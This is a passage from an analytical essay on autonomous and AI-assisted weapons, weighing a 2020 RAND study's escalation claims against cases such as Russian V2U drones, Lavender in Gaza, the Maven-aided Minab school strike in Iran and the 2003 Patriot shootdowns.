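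Even if the account is right in every detail, Russian operators chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and the software did not single out the three people who died. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target. The deaths therefore resulted from a human decision to attack a civilian site, followed by a navigation failure. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". It still meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but it could select only from objects around one petrol station.

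Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her April report had said that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if they included deaths that nobody had documented as thoroughly, so these may not have been the first such deaths.

### Laird's forecast about Russia

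In June 2020, Laird forecast that Russia was unlikely to try to match American autonomous weapons. This was a personal judgment, not a claim from the 2020 report. Laird reasoned that Russia was short of money, with economists expecting its economy to shrink by 5.5 per cent that year, and that it had seldom responded to an American advantage by copying it. Laird expected Moscow to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and suggested that working out what autonomous weapons Russia might field would probably be a waste of time.

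That last piece of advice has not held up well. Russia's government now treats uncrewed systems and AI as overarching priorities, and within six years of the forecast Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Russian engineers put computers costing a few hundred dollars into cheap airframes, whereas Laird had assumed that autonomy would be expensive. By Bondar's count, more than half of the AI-related components that investigators have recovered from Russian uncrewed systems came from companies headquartered in the United States.

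Laird's forecast was more accurate about large, coordinated swarms on the American model, the kind of system Laird had in mind. Kronshtadt, a Russian company, had promoted a jet-sized drone that would direct a swarm of ten smaller ones. Bondar found no confirmed use of anything like it, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The growth of cheap drones also does not show that Moscow cares less about its nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Laird was wrong mainly about what would drive Russia's development of autonomy. Ukrainian jamming drove it, and Laird, who was forecasting competition with the United States, had little reason to consider that.

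### What the war can test

Russia invaded Ukraine deliberately in February 2022, before either side had many autonomous weapons. The war therefore provides very little evidence about whether such weapons make wars more likely to start.

The war in Ukraine provides somewhat more evidence about what happens once fighting has started. The report predicted that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. Ukraine and Russia come close to that arrangement with remotely piloted drones, except that the drones mostly attack people. If Fedorov's casualty figure is roughly right, keeping pilots out of danger has not made the war less deadly for the soldiers they attack. Interceptor drones come closest to the machine-only fighting that Wong's team imagined.

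Neither Bondar nor Kramer describes a case of inadvertent escalation, in which an autonomous weapon widened the war without anyone intending it. The closest is an incident that Bondar dates to May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If software made that decision, the drones attacked people whom no commander had selected. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. Either way, there is no sign that the attack changed the course of the war.

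The lack of a clear case is only weak reassurance, because an attack that nobody ordered would be hard to notice in this war. Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other across a front of some 800 miles, and Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of civilians, so the victims would have good reason to assume that the attack was deliberate. The same attack between two countries at peace would attract far more attention.

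### Incidents outside open war

Drone incidents between states that are not at war are a better guide to how leaders react than the war in Ukraine. In the three best-known incidents, the drones either had remote crews or followed preset routes, so these cases test only RAND's claims about crews.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone that an American crew was operating remotely near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump prepared strikes on three sites, then called them off. He said he did so ten minutes beforehand because a general had estimated 150 deaths, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States imposed more sanctions, and American media reported a cyberattack on Iranian systems. The confrontation went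 no further at the time.

This is much what we would expect from Lin-Greenberg's games. Iran's account also supports RAND's suggestion that having a crew aboard deters attack. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. Hajizadeh had an interest in making Iran look restrained, though Trump publicly accepted that Iran had spared the plane. The ten-minute margin also shows that the loss of a drone can bring two countries close to war.

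The collision over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 was milder. A Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone in international airspace and then struck its propeller, and the drone's remote crew brought it down in the sea. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and released video of the encounter, the two defence ministers spoke by telephone, and American surveillance flights continued. Shugart points out that the fighter's behaviour would have broken the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had had a crew, but the agreement did not cover uncrewed aircraft.

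The Russian pilots may have shown less restraint because the drone had no crew, but in September 2022 a Russian fighter had also released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the same sea. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction, and that incident didn't escalate either. Governments that want to avoid a war can tolerate a good deal, whether or not the aircraft has a crew, at least as long as nobody dies.

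On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Many appear to have been cheap decoys following routes loaded before launch. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of the drones. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. The alliance strengthened its air defences in the east but did not strike back at Russia.

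Governments disagreed about whether the incursion was deliberate. Polish leaders said it was, Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Trump suggested that it might have been a mistake. Jamming can throw a drone off course, so a stray drone looks much like a deliberate probe on radar. That uncertainty helped Poland's allies hold back, because nobody had to treat the flight as an attack. It would also help a state that wanted to test NATO's defences and deny it afterwards.

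Denial is an even larger problem in a case from Germany. DroneXL reports that an explosive drone struck the wing of a Ukrainian An-124 cargo plane at Leipzig, and that American intelligence has linked the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Investigators later found a third drone and 50 grams of a suspected explosive beside the airport, and concluded that the plot was much larger than publicly known. This looks like planned sabotage rather than a misunderstanding between machines. A government has to establish who sent a drone before it can decide how to respond, and DroneXL calls attribution "the hard part".

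## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, militaries have used AI mainly to propose targets, which people then approved and attacked. Neither war was fought between two automated forces, so neither tests the scenario that worried Wong's team. But both show how well human approval works as a check when software produces targets faster than people can review them.

### From data to a strike

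A decision-support system combines satellite and drone images, intercepted calls, phone locations, and databases of known sites that may go back decades, then proposes or ranks targets. Analysts check a proposal, a commander approves it, and planners assign a weapon. After the strike, someone should find out what it hit.

The American military uses the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Officials quoted in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes AI systems that fuse hundreds of intelligence sources, with Maven at the centre. Anthropic's language model Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning within Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces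 in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Generating targets faster doesn't speed up the checking. Suppose ten reviewers each work ten hours a day. They can spend two hours on each target if 50 are proposed a day, but only six minutes if 1,000 are. Commanders can add reviewers or leave some proposals unused, but the easiest course is to let each check get shorter.

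Approval can then become a formality, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and stop looking for evidence against it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests this bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. That seems plausible if the experience includes seeing the system's mistakes. Reviewers who rarely learn what a strike hit may just come to trust the system more.

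More time also won't help a reviewer who has only the information the software used. If both rely on a database that labels a building as a barracks, the reviewer will confirm the label however long the check takes.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system marks people as potential targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting there.

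The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. After officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were linked to militant groups, the army approved the system for wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

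One person would need about 206 hours to review all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no link to Hamas. Checking that each person was male would have caught few of these mistakes, since a man with no such link would pass.

The officers also said that the army often attacked these men at home with their families, and that early in the war it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set those limits, which would have led to many civilian deaths even if Lavender had never identified the wrong man.

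The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the six officers disagree most about what officers did with the software's output. The officers' similar accounts are substantial evidence that some checks were very brief, but they can't establish how common such checks were across the army. Records of individual targets could establish this, but Israel has not published them.

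### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and one of their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer on each, because many people can review targets at once and planners can prepare a list long before a war.

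That morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

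Central Command set the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to sources in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note was missed and that the relevant systems were not connected.

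The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* also summarises CNN's reporting that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

Accounts differ most over the part AI played. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports its sources' view that people were at fault. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it did not create targets directly but helped identify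 points of interest.

Officials told several news organisations that outdated intelligence was to blame, and satellite images show that the site had changed, so the evidence for that explanation is strong. There is much weaker evidence that AI was at fault. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but the Pentagon has not published an answer.

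If CNN's sources are right, Minab is also an unusual example of automation bias, because the software warned people and they overruled it. Over-reliance could still have contributed if commanders assumed that a system drawing on so much data could not be badly wrong about a building. Semafor notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite photos with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

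Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing practice can make the same mistakes faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the timing alone doesn't show that Maven caused the increase.

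The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike has moved slowly. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that a formal investigation would take months. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that the case had been with a military command for months and that leaders had held off ordering the usual detailed intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings that same month. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, so what the public knows about the causes comes mostly from unnamed officials.

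### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

RAND's summary of the 2020 study suggests that past cases of autonomous systems hitting friendly or civilian targets may help explain future failures, but it includes no examples. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, provides two well-documented cases. Its radar tracks flying objects, its software classifies them by how they fly, and the system can fire automatically or with its crew's approval.

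In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning to base for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

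*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents including the Patriot shootdowns, traces such failures to the way militaries buy software. Contractors often write the software with little input from the people who will use it, so the causes of an accident may predate the battle by decades.

The Minab attack resembles the Tornado case. The target had the wrong label, the information that could have corrected it was elsewhere, and the people approving the attack had little reason to doubt what they saw. The similarity supports RAND's view that past accidents are a useful guide to new ones.

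The Patriot crew, however, had less time to decide, because they believed that a missile was about to hit them. Nobody in Minab was about to attack, and the planners could have left the site off the first day's list until someone had checked it. Narrower criteria or a better data link might have saved the Tornado. In Minab, the platform already had alerts, and commanders would have had to accept a slower start to the war to prevent the strike.

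### What the cases mean for RAND's claims

Wong's team considered it safer for people to make the decisions, partly because people can stop to reconsider. The officers' account of Lavender and CNN's account of Minab suggest that this protection depends on how much time people have and whether they use it. The 2020 study focused more on machines that act faster than people can intervene. In Gaza and Iran, people were formally in charge, so the problem was closer to the distorted human judgment that Burdette and colleagues later considered the greater danger.

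These cases are much better evidence about harm to civilians than about escalation between rivals. Israel and the United States chose to fight these campaigns against much weaker opponents. Iran is retaliating for a war that killed its supreme leader on the first day, so nobody can isolate the effect of the strike on one school.

There is no good evidence that an error by targeting software changed the course of either war. The closest case in Gaza came in April 2024, when Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. Under American pressure, Israel agreed within days to open more routes for aid, but the fighting continued. The Israeli military blamed the strike on officers who had misidentified the vehicles, not on software. In Iran, the war continued after Minab. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations has cited the use of AI in the war as a cause of escalation and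 miscalculation, but this is a warring party's argument, not evidence of a particular turning point.

An older accident may have had a larger effect. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians argue that Iranian leaders thought the shootdown was deliberate and a sign that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. If these historians are right, Iran's leaders misread an accident as a signal, as RAND would later fear, and this helped end the war. Iran was already losing ground, however, so the shootdown was at most one reason for the ceasefire.

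AI may have influenced the Iran war more through what it did well than through its errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. American forces struck 13,000 targets in little more than a month, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Arquilla (2026) likewise argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that AI-aided air power failed. Neither account establishes that confidence in AI helped persuade Washington to start the war. If it did, that would matter more for deterrence than any single targeting error, because leaders who expect a quick win are harder to deter.

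### Whether planning caught up

The 2020 study warned that planning had fallen behind the technology. The Defense Department issued the main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from that review. These resemble the missile defences that the allies switched to full autonomy in the study's wargame.

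The 2023 version of the directive was still current at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI published contract terms with the Pentagon that cited it. Its testing requirements are mostly meant to prevent weapons from failing or attacking the wrong target. They offer less protection against inadvertent escalation and have little bearing on Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire weapons. The Pentagon could have complied fully with the directive and still hit the school in Minab.

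China and the United States have agreed on one limit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in Lima in November 2024. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It also leaves both countries free to automate the ships, aircraft and submarines that would meet in a conventional crisis.
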